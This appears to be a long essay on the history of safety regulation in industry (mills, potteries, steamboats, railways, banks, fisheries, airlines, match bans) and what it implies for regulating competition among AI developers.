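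The Ten Hours Act of 1847 limited women, and young people aged 13 to 18, to ten hours of work a day. John Fielden, who led the campaign for it in Parliament, owned cotton mills, though many other mill owners opposed it. Some employers got around the Act by working people in relays that started and stopped at different times, so an inspector who found a woman at her loom in the evening couldn't tell how long she had been there.

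A court upheld the relays in 1850. Parliament responded that year by requiring the women and young people to work within the same twelve-hour period, with breaks for meals. In return, it let employers keep them at work for ten and a half hours on weekdays. The new limit was less strict, but an inspector could enforce it by checking the time.

Workers gave up some pay for shorter hours. Leonard Horner, one of the inspectors, had 10,270 men in 181 factories questioned in 1848. Some men's weekly pay had fallen from 10 shillings to 7 shillings and sixpence, partly because employers had also cut wage rates, yet many of them still said they preferred the ten-hour day.

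Historians disagree about whether the Acts reduced the number of working children. In a survey of 143 water mills in 1788, children made up about two-thirds of the workers on powered machinery. By 1835, before the 1833 Act had taken full effect, people under 18 made up 43% of the workforce in 982 mills. The surveys counted workers differently, but they suggest the share was already falling. Clark Nardinelli, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day 4165* (2023), credits the long-term decline in child labour to new technology and rising incomes.

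More recent work casts doubt on both explanations for the early period. *Child labour and industrialization* (You and Tertzakian, 2025) uses age certificates and school records from cotton factories to argue that neither technical change nor the early Acts quickly reduced children's factory work. The laws may still have shortened the working day for children who stayed in the mills.

Shorter hours also left some dangers in place, including dust in the air. An official report of 1861, which Marx reprints, put deaths from lung disease at 708 per 100,000 men in the cotton town of Blackburn, compared with 305 in eight healthy farming districts. Some of the men who died in Blackburn had damaged their lungs before 1847.

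### The pottery firms that asked for a law

The early Factory Acts did not cover potteries. By the early 1860s, about 11,000 children and young people worked in Staffordshire's potteries, 4,500 of them aged twelve or under. Some turned potters' wheels all day. Others carried moulds into drying rooms where the temperature often reached 120 to 130 degrees Fahrenheit (49 to 54 degrees Celsius). They worked eleven or twelve hours a day under the best masters and as many as fourteen under the worst, according to *Bill 55 Second Reading*, Hansard's record of an 1864 House of Commons debate.

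Dust from clay and flint also harmed the adults. In Stoke-upon-Trent, lung and chest diseases killed 1,309 of every 100,000 men aged 45 to 55 each year, nearly twice the rate for England and Wales.

Twenty-six leading firms, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned the government for "some legislative enactment". The Children's Employment Commission printed the petition in its first report in 1863 (p. 322, according to Marx). The firms regretted the harm to children but said they could not prevent it by "any scheme of agreement between the manufacturers". AI developers made a similar argument in 2026.

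Marx took the memorial as proof that competition prevents employers from limiting hours voluntarily. It suited his argument, but Henry Bruce, the minister who introduced the bill, read it much the same way. Bruce told the Commons that only some of the employers would have accepted an agreement. The district had 180 potteries, so the signatories would have had many rivals to persuade.

The pottery firms wanted a law partly to bind their competitors and partly to gain more power over their own workers. The adult potters often hired the children themselves. Many potters did little work on Monday and Tuesday, then kept the children late for the rest of the week to catch up. The magazine *Once a Week* explained in September 1863 that the firms could not control these men without the law's help. An employer who tried risked a walkout that would stop the whole works, because each group of potters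 depended on the others.

Many potters petitioned against the bill. *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation* (Doepke and Zilibotti, 2005) offers one explanation for such a split among workers. In its model, workers who compete with children for jobs support a ban unless their own children earn a large part of the family's income. *Once a Week* reported that potters threatened to quit if steam engines replaced the children and took "the bread out of their children's mouths".

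The manufacturers also disputed the details. The government proposed the half-time system of the Factory Acts, under which a child from the age of eight spent part of the day at work and part at school. Many manufacturers preferred to ban work under ten, as the law on coal mines did. But that law let a boy of ten or eleven work underground if a "competent schoolmaster" certified that he could read and write. School inspectors in several mining districts reported that the certificates had achieved little, partly because almost any schoolmaster could sign them. School attendance, which the half-time system required, was easier to check.

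Parliament passed the bill in 1864 with the half-time system in it. The Act also covered several smaller trades, including match factories, although it left white phosphorus matches legal. The government dropped one group of cloth-finishing trades after employers in Bradford and other towns objected.

Charles Adderley, a member of Parliament for the area, called the Factory Act "a protection of the good manufacturer against the bad". The act may also have protected large manufacturers against small ones. Factories in Glasgow and Newcastle already used machinery for some of the children's work, but small potteries said they could not afford it.

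Pottery work remained dangerous after the Act. As late as 1898 and 1899, new rules raised the minimum age to 14 in all potteries and to 15 in the most dangerous jobs, such as dipping ware in glaze, according to *Scriven's Report on Child Labour in the pottery industry in 1840*, a local history page.

Marx also describes employers trying a voluntary agreement instead of a law. In 1871, when raw cotton was expensive, mill owners in Blackburn agreed to shorten their hours for a fixed period. According to Marx, the richer firms, which both spun and wove cotton, used the cut in production to expand at the expense of small employers. The small employers therefore urged their workers to campaign for a law setting a nine-hour day, and promised them money for the campaign.

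### Exploding steamboats

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that steamboat boiler explosions killed some 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Most happened at or near a dock. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the main drive shaft, so they stopped when the boat did. Crews kept the fires burning during stops to avoid wasting time raising steam again. The water level could then fall until the fire overheated and weakened the exposed metal.

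A boat that let its fires go out at every stop would have arrived later than its rivals. Owners also had trouble finding good engineers, and some engineers had trained for only three months. A better engineer cost more, and passengers had little way of telling whether a boat had one.

Alabama required inspections in 1826, and five other states passed similar laws over the next decade. These laws applied only to travel within each state and achieved almost nothing, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*.

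People also didn't know why boilers burst. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed about 60 people, and the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and few people who worked on the rivers knew about it.

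Steamboat owners opposed federal regulation, and some people doubted that the Constitution allowed it, according to *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a student paper at Harvard. Congress acted only after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151 people. The law it passed that year, the first federal safety regulation, was weak. Inspectors had to examine boilers twice a year, but the law didn't define a safe boiler. The inspectors' only income from the work was the $5 that owners paid them for each inspection, so an inspector who failed boilers risked losing customers.

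The 1838 Act also treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay.

*Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before Congress passed a stronger law in August 1852. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply only about 240 explosion deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, so the larger number probably includes other waters or other kinds of accident.

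The 1852 Act created a federal inspection service, whose inspectors had to test each boiler every year by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They also licensed engineers and pilots. Boats had to carry a safety valve locked against tampering by the crew and keep their boilers supplied with water.

Shipowners on the east coast tended to oppose the new law, but many western owners wanted changes, including inspections at the government's expense, and pushed for mandatory licences for engineers. Langlois and colleagues suggest that licensing may have solved a prisoner's dilemma, since no owner could then save money by hiring an unqualified engineer. The owners also persuaded Congress to drop the presumption that an explosion showed negligence, which lowered their risk of losing in court.

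The table gives simple averages of Langlois and colleagues' yearly figures for the western rivers. A person-mile is one mile travelled by one passenger or crew member.

| Period | Explosions per 100 million person-miles | Deaths per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–37, no federal law | 3.5 | 27 |
| 1839–52, under the 1838 Act | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1853–60, under the 1852 Act | 0.2 | 3 |

The largest fall came before the 1852 Act, and the statistical tests detected no effect from the 1838 Act. Boilermakers and crews had gradually improved their equipment and methods. Around 1850, for example, boats began to use a separate pump that kept supplying water to the boilers at the dock.

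The 1852 Act seems to have had an effect of its own. Langlois and colleagues projected the earlier trend forward and found that actual explosion rates were below the projection in every year from 1853 to 1860, by 77% in 1853 and 42% in 1860. On the earlier trend, boats would have reached the 1853 rate in about 1864. So the law may have brought the improvement forward by about a decade, although other changes in the early 1850s could explain part of the gap.

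The yearly figures imply about 1,190 deaths from explosions in the eight years to 1852 and about 580 in the next eight, although people travelled 72% more miles. But the data end in 1860, five years before the boilers of the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis and more than 1,100 people died. An eight-year average can leave out a rare disaster that kills more people than all the explosions in those eight years.

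Regulators could also choose the wrong remedy. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) examines the failure of a safety device that the Treasury introduced on the western rivers, where engineers rebelled against it.

### Couplers and brakes on the railways

Until the 1890s most American freight cars had link-and-pin couplers. A worker usually stood between two cars as they came together, guided an iron link into a socket and dropped in a pin to hold it. If he made a small mistake, he could lose a hand or be killed. To slow the train, brakemen ran along the roofs and turned a brake wheel on each car, often in the dark or on ice.

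Coupling cars killed 433 railway workers and injured 11,277 in the year to June 1893, according to the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that regulated railways. That was about a sixth of all deaths among railway employees and more than a third of the injuries.

Inventors had already found workable solutions. George Westinghouse introduced an automatic air brake in 1872, which let the engineer brake the whole train from the locomotive. Eli Janney patented a coupler in 1873 that locked when two cars met. But in 1890 only about a tenth of cars and locomotives had automatic couplers.

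A railway got little benefit from being the only one to buy safe couplers, because freight cars travelled over many companies' lines. Its workers still had to join its new cars to other companies' old ones, which used link-and-pin couplers, and joining the two types could be even more dangerous than joining two old cars. Air brakes had a similar problem because a car without an air hose cut off the brakes on every car behind it.

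Railways also paid for few of the injuries, so even a patient owner had little financial reason to prevent them. Courts generally held that workers had accepted the known risks of the job, and often refused compensation if a fellow worker's mistake had caused the accident.

The railways solved part of the problem themselves. Their technical association tested brakes on long freight trains in 1886 and 1887, and in 1887 it chose Janney's design as the standard coupler. The patent's owners gave up their rights over the shape of the coupling surfaces, so rival manufacturers could make compatible couplers. But the association could not make railways buy them. Several states passed coupler laws in the 1880s, but they approved different designs, which did not help railways whose cars crossed state lines.

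Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer who became a state railway commissioner, campaigned for years for a national safety law. Railway workers' unions joined him, as did President Benjamin Harrison, who told Congress that railway workers faced a danger "as great as that of a soldier in time of war". Many railway managers opposed federal rules, citing the cost and arguing that Congress might mandate a design before engineers had finished improving it.

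The Safety Appliance Act of March 1893 required railways to use couplers that locked on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. It also required enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control the train. The railways could choose the designs. Each violation carried a $100 penalty, and if a car that violated the Act injured a worker, the company could no longer argue that he had accepted the risk.

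Congress gave the railways until January 1898 to install the equipment. The Commission extended the deadline to August 1900 because many cars still lacked it. The Commission had no regular inspectors of its own until about that time. The extensions mostly helped poorer railways that had put off the expense. Large companies that had already bought the equipment gained more from a firm deadline, since their workers were safer once other companies' cars had matching equipment. Westinghouse's company and the coupler manufacturers gained customers.

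By 1900 about 95% of cars and locomotives had automatic couplers. Coupling injuries fell from about 5,200 in the year to June 1900 to about 2,800 the next year. In the year to June 1902, coupling killed about 170 workers, roughly 60% fewer than in 1893, although the railways employed over a third more people.

The timing suggests that the deadline mattered, but railways had begun to adopt the new couplers before the Act, and nobody can know how fast they would have switched without it. Train crews remained in great danger. About one in 115 crew members died at work in 1893, and about one in 135 in 1902. Longer, heavier trains and busier lines created new risks that couplers could not remove.

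Courts also had to close a gap in the law. In August 1900 a worker named Johnson lost his hand in Utah while trying to join a locomotive to a dining car. Both had automatic couplers, but the two types would not lock together. A federal appeals court ruled for the railway, and the Supreme Court did not overturn that decision until 1904.

### Why effective laws took decades

For each industry, the delay in the table starts at an early sign that people knew of the danger or had a remedy. These starting points differ, so the delays are only roughly comparable.

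| Industry | Early sign | Effective national rule | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textile mills | First law for apprentices, 1802 | Uniform working period, 1850 | 48 years |
| Potteries | First official inquiry finished, 1841 | Factory Act extended to potteries, 1864 | 23 years |
| Steamboats | Start of the estimate of deaths, 1816 | Boiler tests and a federal inspection service, 1852 | 36 years |
| Railways | Patent for the coupler later adopted, 1873 | Deadline for equipment, 1900 | 27 years |

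Engineers needed some of this time to understand boilers and agree on a coupler. But Parliament had much of the evidence about the potteries by 1843, two years after the first inquiry there ended. Shaftesbury, who had called for that inquiry, said in 1863 that the country had not been "ripe" for many of its recommendations at the time of the inquiry, according to Hansard. Employers' fears also proved exaggerated. Sir Francis Crossley, a carpet manufacturer and member of Parliament, admitted in 1864 that he had greatly feared the first Factory Act but had since seen its good effects.

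The harm in all these industries was easy to see and kept happening, which gave campaigners new evidence each year. Dramatic accidents mattered more than the overall risk. Western steamboats were already much safer per mile in 1852 than in 1830, but a single explosion could kill dozens of people in front of a crowd. AI incidents that kill nobody may have less effect on legislators, and a catastrophic loss of control might leave no opportunity to pass a better law.

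An effective rule also needed a test that an ordinary inspector could carry out. For a boiler, the inspector checked whether it held one and a half times its working pressure. Because the boiler was filled with cold water, a weak one usually leaked instead of exploding. Evaluators have no agreed way to put an AI model under more strain than it will meet in use, or to know how much extra strain would be enough. AI laws can more easily require things an inspector can already check, such as a waiting period, an incident report or access for outside evaluators.

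National laws worked best where competitors could not avoid them. A steamboat on the Mississippi had no foreign rivals on the same route, and a railway could not move its tracks abroad. British mill owners did compete with foreign ones. Belgium still had no limit on children's hours in 1862, which its government, according to Marx, blamed on fierce opposition to any interference with the "perfect freedom of labour". Even so, Britain had limited hours for decades while its cotton industry remained the largest in the world. Britain could go first partly because it was well ahead, an advantage that a country only months ahead in AI may not have.

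## Limiting competition to give firms a future worth protecting

The factory and boiler laws specified which precautions firms had to take. A government can instead let firms choose their own precautions, and make their future profits large enough that they won't want to risk losing them. American regulators did this with banks for much of the twentieth century by limiting competition among them. A bank that expects decades of good profits has a lot to lose if it fails. Economists call the value of those expected profits the bank's franchise value.

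### When a bank gambles

*Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (Hellmann, Murdock and Stiglitz, 2000) models a bank that can lend its depositors' money safely or gamble with it. Suppose the bank takes 100 in deposits and owes the depositors 103 a year later. Safe loans return 104, which leaves a profit of 1. Risky loans return about 104.7 nine times out of ten, and 50 otherwise. The bank keeps about 1.7 if the risky loans succeed, but if they fail, it closes and a public insurer repays the depositors. The bank's expected profit from gambling is therefore about 1.5, or 0.5 more than from safe lending, even though the risky loans return about 5 less on average.

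The bank may still lend safely, because a failed gamble also ends its business. If safe lending earns π a year and the discount factor is δ, the franchise value of a bank that always lends safely is

V = π + δπ + δ²π + … = π / (1 − δ).

Let g be the one-year gain from gambling and θ the chance that the gamble succeeds. A bank that gambles this year and lends safely afterwards expects

π + g + δθV.

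If it lends safely this year too, it expects π + δV. Safe lending is at least as good when

g ≤ δ(1 − θ)V.

The right-hand side is the chance of failure multiplied by the future profits that failure would destroy. Replacing V with π/(1 − δ) and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ g / (g + (1 − θ)π).

With π = 1, g = 0.5 and θ = 0.9, the discount factor must be at least 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. If safe lending earns 2 a year instead of 1, the minimum falls to 0.5/0.7, or 0.71.

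The same condition is simpler in terms of the yearly discount rate r, where δ = 1/(1 + r). The bank lends safely if r is no higher than (1 − θ)π/g, so doubling its profits doubles the highest discount rate at which it still lends safely.

| Yearly profit from safe lending | Lowest discount factor at which the bank stays prudent | Highest discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.83 | 20% |
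| 0.5 | 0.91 | 10% |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 4% |

Higher profits give the bank's owners more to lose, without making them more patient. Protection from rivals can also lengthen the bank's horizon more directly. A bank that discounts at 15% a year has a discount factor of 0.87, so it lends safely when π is 1. If it also sees a 10% chance each year that a competitor will put it out of business, its effective discount factor falls to 0.78, and it gambles.

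Banks compete for deposits by offering higher interest, which reduces their profits. In the model, strong enough competition makes every bank gamble. The usual remedy is a capital requirement, which makes the owners put in more of their own money, which they lose if the bank fails. But capital is expensive, so the requirement also lowers the bank's profits in every future year. Hellmann and colleagues show that for a very patient bank, the reduction in future profits can matter more than the owners' extra money at risk, so the requirement makes gambling more attractive.

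They recommend adding a ceiling on the interest banks can pay depositors. A ceiling can help even if it is above the rate prudent banks offer. A gambling bank expects to earn more on each deposit, so it wants to grow quickly by outbidding other banks, and the ceiling prevents this. They suggest a direct limit on how fast a bank can grow might work for the same reason.

### American banks before and after deregulation

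In 1933 Congress banned interest on checking accounts and told the Federal Reserve to cap rates on savings. According to Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025), an influential theory at the time blamed the Depression partly on "excess competition" among banks. In this view, banks had bid up deposit rates in the 1920s and then bought risky assets to pay for them.

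Few American banks failed in the next few decades, but the ceilings probably did little to prevent failures. The highest permitted rate on savings was 2.5% in 1936, when Treasury bills paid less than 0.25%, and still 2.5% in 1955, when they paid 1.75%. Banks would rarely have wanted to pay more until market rates rose in the 1960s.

Other rules probably did more to protect profits. Regulators limited new banks in areas that already had enough of them. Before 1970 about two-thirds of the states restricted branches, and a 1956 federal law in effect stopped bank holding companies from expanding into other states (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, *Banks with Something to Lose*, 1996). These protections weakened from the 1970s, as states relaxed their rules and money market funds offered savers an alternative to banks. In the 1980s almost 100 banks failed a year on average, the most in fifty years.

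In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) argued that losing protection from competition had led banks to take more risk. Keeley studied 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 and measured franchise value as the ratio of a bank's market value to the book value of its assets. Banks with higher ratios held more capital and paid less to borrow from uninsured lenders, which suggests that those lenders considered them safer.

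Demsetz and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 100 bank holding companies between 1986 and 1994. Those with low franchise value had more volatile share prices than those with high franchise value in every year except 1989, when the two groups were about equal. Banks with high franchise value were about as likely as others to make risky loans, but they spread them more widely and held more capital.

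Neither study establishes causation, because good management could make a bank both valuable and safe. The measurements are also flawed, because bad loans lower a bank's share price, which makes its franchise value look smaller and its shares more volatile even if the bank never chose to take more risk. Other studies had mixed results, and some found that the relationship depended on the years they examined.

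### Why the savings and loans failed

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits that savers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money as fixed-rate mortgages lasting up to thirty years. A thrift with mortgages paying 6% loses money every year if it has to pay depositors 10%. The sharp rise in interest rates around 1980 wiped out much of the industry's capital. Many thrifts then bought junk bonds and commercial property, hoping to recover. Hellmann and colleagues cite estimated losses of $180 billion, or 3.2% of American GDP.

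Rising interest rates best explain how the crisis began, and they may also have reduced franchise value without any change in competition. DeMarzo, Krishnamurthy and Nagel (2024) estimate in *Interest Rate Risk in Banking* that a bank's franchise value falls when rates rise, which adds to the losses on its existing loans.

Deposit insurance made the gambling possible, because insured savers had no reason to leave a reckless thrift. Several American states introduced deposit insurance early in the twentieth century, and the Cato Institute's *Stealing Deposits* describes research that found it made their banks riskier. But federal insurance had existed since the 1930s, so it can't explain by itself why the trouble started when it did. Congress did raise the insurance limit per depositor from $40,000 to $100,000 in 1980.

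Congress also began phasing out the interest ceilings in 1980, and in 1982 it let thrifts move further away from mortgages. With so many changes in about three years, the national figures can't show how much each one contributed. The explanations are also compatible, since in the model's condition insurance and the new lending powers raise g, the gain from gambling, while high interest rates and stronger competition lower V.

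A better test comes from Texas, where falling oil prices and a new federal tax law caused a property crash in the mid-1980s. House prices in Houston fell by more than 30% between 1984 and the end of 1987. Jie Gan's *Banking market structure and financial stability* (2004) examines how the state's thrifts responded. All of them had deposit insurance and all suffered from the crash, so neither factor can easily explain why some became more reckless than others.

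Thrifts that faced fewer local competitors had higher franchise value before the crash. Afterwards, those with low franchise value were more likely to increase their risk, while those with good prospects tended to become more cautious. This is fairly strong evidence that limiting competition can make firms more cautious by giving them a future worth protecting. But Jie Gan found that the number of competitors depended almost entirely on population density, so the thrifts facing the most competition were mostly in cities, where they may also have had more chances to lend to property developers.

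Regulators made the problem worse by letting many insolvent thrifts stay open. Their owners had nothing left to lose, so even a very bad gamble was worth taking. In Hellmann and colleagues' model, the regulator closes every failed bank immediately. If owners instead expect a rescue half the time, their expected loss halves, and a bank earning 1 a year stays prudent only if its discount rate is at most 10%, rather than 20%.

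### Ending the race to fish

Fishing regulators often set a limit on the total catch and close the season when boats reach it. Each crew then tries to catch as much as it can before the others fill the limit. Owners buy bigger and faster boats, which fill the limit sooner, and the season gets shorter. By the early 1990s the halibut season on the main Alaskan grounds had shrunk to two or three openings a year of about 24 hours each. A crew that stayed in port because of a storm could lose half its catch for the year.

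In 1995 the government gave each eligible boat owner a fixed percentage of the total halibut catch, known as a catch share, which the owner could sell. Crews could now choose when to fish, and the season lasted about eight months. Rescues and deaths at sea became less frequent, but catch shares may not explain the whole improvement. Only a few people had died each year before the change, and federal rules on life rafts and survival suits had recently come into force.

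Other fisheries slowed down too. *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith, 2017) compared 39 American fisheries with similar ones that had not adopted catch shares, before and after the change, and found that catch shares lengthened the season on average. Sea Grant's *Research highlight* (2017) reports some exceptions where boats caught several species. Crews sometimes hurried to catch the less valuable fish so that they could take more time over the others.

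A catch share slows the race because an owner no longer gains by fishing faster than the others. Suppose ten boats share a limit of 1,000 tonnes. If they race to fill it, an owner who buys a faster engine might catch 120 tonnes instead of 100. With a fixed share of 10%, the owner gets 100 tonnes with either engine, so even one who plans to retire next year has no reason to rush.

A catch share can also give its owner a longer horizon, because the share is worth more if fish become more plentiful and the regulator raises the total catch. In 2008 KUCB's *Catch shares might save fisheries* reported the theory that such long-lasting rights give fishers an incentive to protect the stock. But the incentive is weak for a fisher acting alone. An owner with 2% of the catch who leaves a fish in the sea gives up the whole fish but gets only about 2% of whatever it adds to later catches. The owner has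 a better reason to support a lower limit for everyone than to fish less alone.

In *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?*, Costello, Gaines and Lynham (2008) examined more than 11,000 fisheries worldwide from 1950 to 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below 10% of its record high. Fisheries with catch shares were half as likely as the others to have collapsed by 2003, and those that had used catch shares longest did best, according to Pacific Standard's *Teach a Man to Share a Fish, and He’ll Fish Forever*.

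Only about 1% of the fisheries used catch shares, and most of those were in countries with good regulators. Costello and colleagues tried to allow for such differences, but a country that can enforce individual shares can usually also enforce a total limit. The catch is also an imperfect measure of how many fish are left. The ecologist Timothy Essington (2010) later found that catch shares in North American fisheries made stocks and catches steadier from year to year, but generally not larger. The evidence that catch shares end the race to fish is therefore stronger than the evidence that they protect the fish.

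### Airlines after 1978

From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which American airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. It never admitted a new company to the group of major long-distance airlines. Congress removed these controls in 1978. New airlines entered the market, and some established ones went bankrupt, including Braniff in 1982.

The airline accident rate kept falling through the 1980s, even though airlines' profits were no longer protected from competition. If protected profits had been the main reason that airlines were safe, accidents should have become more common.

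Profits may still have affected safety. The economist Nancy Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable ones tended to have more accidents and other safety incidents, especially if they were small. An airline short of money may delay maintenance or hire less experienced pilots. Accidents might therefore have fallen even faster if competition had not reduced the profits of weaker airlines.

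Airlines had other reasons to be careful. The Federal Aviation Administration kept its authority over aircraft, maintenance and pilots after 1978, and a bankrupt airline had to meet the same standards as a rich one. A crash also becomes public within hours, and passengers can book with another airline the next day. Aircraft and warning systems were improving as well.

A bank's risks are hard to see, because a bad loan can look like a good one for years. Protecting a firm's profits is more useful when inspectors can't check its precautions directly. AI resembles banking in this respect, since evaluators can't yet reliably tell whether a new model is safe. But that also makes it hard for a regulator to know whether a protected developer is being careful in return.

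### Who pays for the protection

Customers pay much of the cost of protecting a firm's profits. In late 1979, an ordinary savings account at an American bank could pay no more than 5.25%, while Treasury bills paid over 10%. Someone with $1,000 in savings lost about $50 a year compared with the Treasury rate, and couldn't buy a Treasury bill instead because the smallest cost $10,000. Regulators set looser limits on large deposits, and President Carter called the controls "unfair to the small saver". Air passengers also paid more because of regulation. Before 1978, airlines that flew only within Texas or California were exempt from federal fare controls, and they often charged about half as much as federally regulated airlines did for similar distances.

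Firms also find other ways to compete, which use up some of the protected profit. Banks offered toasters and umbrellas to new depositors, according to Federal Reserve History, and regulated airlines added flights and left many seats empty. Savers who could move their money put it in money market funds, which had no ceiling on interest rates. An AI developer that couldn't compete on price or release dates might spend more on hiring its rivals' researchers.

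Protection also keeps badly run firms in business. The Cato Institute's *The Benefits of Branching Deregulation* reports that limits on bank branches had held back better-run banks, and that lifting them led to lower interest rates on loans and faster economic growth. The limits had also left many banks dependent on one town or one crop, which made them more likely to fail after a bad harvest even though the limits protected their profits in ordinary years.

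Limiting competition also hurts newcomers. The federal government gave Alaskan halibut shares free to people who had owned or leased boats in the late 1980s, while crew members mostly got nothing and later entrants had to buy shares. Sea Grant notes that critics say catch shares concentrate fishing rights in corporations at the expense of small operators. AI developers are already accused of wanting rules that shut out challengers, and a policy designed to protect their profits would make that accusation much harder to answer.

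### Which profits to protect

Protecting an AI developer's profits would reduce racing only if the developer could keep them without winning the race. A bank with a local monopoly, for example, earns its profits by staying open. A government that promised the whole AI market to the first firm to build a certain system would also create large future profits, but every firm would race to win them.

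In Li Gan's model of three AI laboratories, a racing laboratory requires an 8.25% cut in the hazard before it will wait another month. The contest accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that figure. This part is proportional to the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain, which is 3 out of 6.

| | Secure business of each laboratory | Prize for the winner | Hazard reduction needed before a laboratory waits a month |
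|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 3 | 8.25% |
| Protection for every laboratory | 3 | 3 | 4.5% |
| Protection for the winner | 1 | 9 | 12% |

Both kinds of protection double total profits from 6 to 12. If the extra profits go to every laboratory, each becomes more willing to wait, though still much less willing than under a common rule. If they go to the winner, each becomes less willing to wait than before.

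A government would struggle to guarantee AI firms a secure business. A fishing regulator can weigh the catch and allot each fisher a percentage, but nobody can fix the total amount of AI that way. Customers may also want the best model however officials divide the market. A domestic guarantee wouldn't protect American firms from Chinese competitors abroad.

Protected profits also do little to prevent harm to people outside the firm. A bank that makes bad loans loses its own business, but a firm that harms outsiders may stay open. If such a harm closes the firm only with probability q, the firm stays prudent when

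r ≤ q(1 − θ)π / g.

In the banking example, a firm with the higher profit (π = 2) that discounts at 15% a year is careful if every disaster closes it, because its discount rate is below the limit of 40%. If only a quarter of disasters can be traced to it, the limit falls to 10% and the firm takes the risk. An AI developer might be in this position if criminals used its model to write malicious software and investigators couldn't tell which model they had used.

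A firm with a valuable future also has more reason to hide evidence of harm. American cigarette makers had large future profits to protect, and in 2006 a federal judge found that the leading companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. An AI developer that discovered a serious flaw in its main product would have a similar reason to keep quiet, unless outside evaluators could find the flaw or employees could safely report it.

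## Governments restraining their industries across borders

A government that wants to restrain foreign competitors as well as its own firms needs other governments to agree, and any of them can refuse.

### Why patient states can be slow to agree

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, patient players find it easier to cooperate. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts that patience helps states keep an agreement, but argues that it can stop them from reaching one. States must first agree on terms, and they usually prefer different ones. A state that expects to live with the result for decades has more reason to hold out for a better deal.

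In Fearon's model, two states are bargaining over two possible deals, each of which favours one of them. Suppose each state loses 5 a year until one gives in, and then gets 1 a year if the deal favours it or 0 if the deal favours its rival. At a discount rate of 10%, the better deal is worth 1/0.1, or 10, more to a state today than the worse one. A state loses 5 a year by waiting, so it keeps waiting only if its rival gives in at a rate of at least 0.5 a year. If both give in at that rate, they take a year on average to agree.

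More generally, if D is the yearly difference between the two deals, C is what a state gains each year from the worse deal compared with no deal, and r is the discount rate, the average wait is

D / (2rC).

The wait therefore gets longer as the discount rate falls. The last column of the table shows the other effect of patience, assuming that a state gets 10 a year while it cheats unnoticed and that cooperation ends permanently once the other state finds out.

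| Discount rate | Average wait for an agreement | Longest detection lag at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 6 months | 2.0 years |
| 10% a year | 1 year | 4.1 years |
| 5% a year | 2 years | 8.1 years |
| 3% a year | 3.3 years | 13.5 years |

These waits are the longest average delays the model produces, but the states may also agree at once. If they can choose any compromise between their positions, the delay may disappear, or it may persist because a state can hold out to convince the other that it doesn't need a deal.

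A state that loses less from having no agreement can wait longer, so it is more likely to get the terms it wants. When many states negotiate, however, a state that holds out risks the others going ahead without it if they don't need its participation. Like a higher discount rate, that risk makes the state less willing to wait.

Fearon also warns against judging the danger of cheating by the negotiations that take place. If states expect cheating to go unnoticed, they have little reason to bargain seriously. In the 1950s the Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors, and American officials used arms control talks largely to win over public opinion. The two sides began bargaining seriously over missiles once satellites let each count the other's.

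### White phosphorus matches

Nineteenth-century match factories used white phosphorus because it was cheap and made matches that lit on any rough surface. Its fumes gave some workers "phossy jaw", in which the jawbone slowly died. Doctors had reported 22 cases in Europe by 1845, according to the history website Matchgirls 1888. Safety matches made with red phosphorus were on sale from the 1850s, but they lit only on a specially prepared surface, and many customers preferred white phosphorus matches.

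Governments had a lasting interest in healthier workers, while manufacturers wanted to keep selling white phosphorus matches, which were cheap and which foreign firms would go on selling if they stopped. Finland and Denmark still banned the matches on their own, in 1872 and 1874, but no other country on one website's list did so until France in 1897.

By then two French chemists, Sévène and Cahen, had found a better substitute, phosphorus sesquisulphide, which made matches that lit anywhere and didn't cause the disease. Bryant & May, the leading British manufacturer, bought their patent rights in 1900, according to *Chronology of the global match industry*. A court had fined the company in 1898 for "systematic neglect", and in 1901 the company said it would stop using white phosphorus.

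In 1905 delegates from several European countries met in Berne and drafted a ban on white phosphorus matches, which were poisonous. It would take effect only if Japan and every country at the conference accepted it. Japan was included because it exported cheap matches across Asia, but this would have let a country outside the conference block the agreement. In 1906 seven states signed a convention without that condition. They agreed to ban the manufacture, sale and import of the matches, so their firms would not face cheaper white phosphorus matches at home, though they might still lose sales abroad.

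A complete ban has few terms to dispute, so the states had little to gain by holding out. Other states joined gradually. Britain passed its own ban in 1908, and a government account in FRASER, an archive of American economic documents, lists China, India, Japan, Norway and Belgium among the later members.

The United States never joined, partly because officials doubted that Congress had the power to ban what factories made within a state. Many Americans also thought the country had no problem. The physician Alice Hamilton recalled that doctors had assured her American match factories were too clean to cause phossy jaw. Then the labour reformer John Andrews showed her his report of more than 150 cases, as Appalachian History's *The pitiful victims live in a protracted hell* (2017) recounts.

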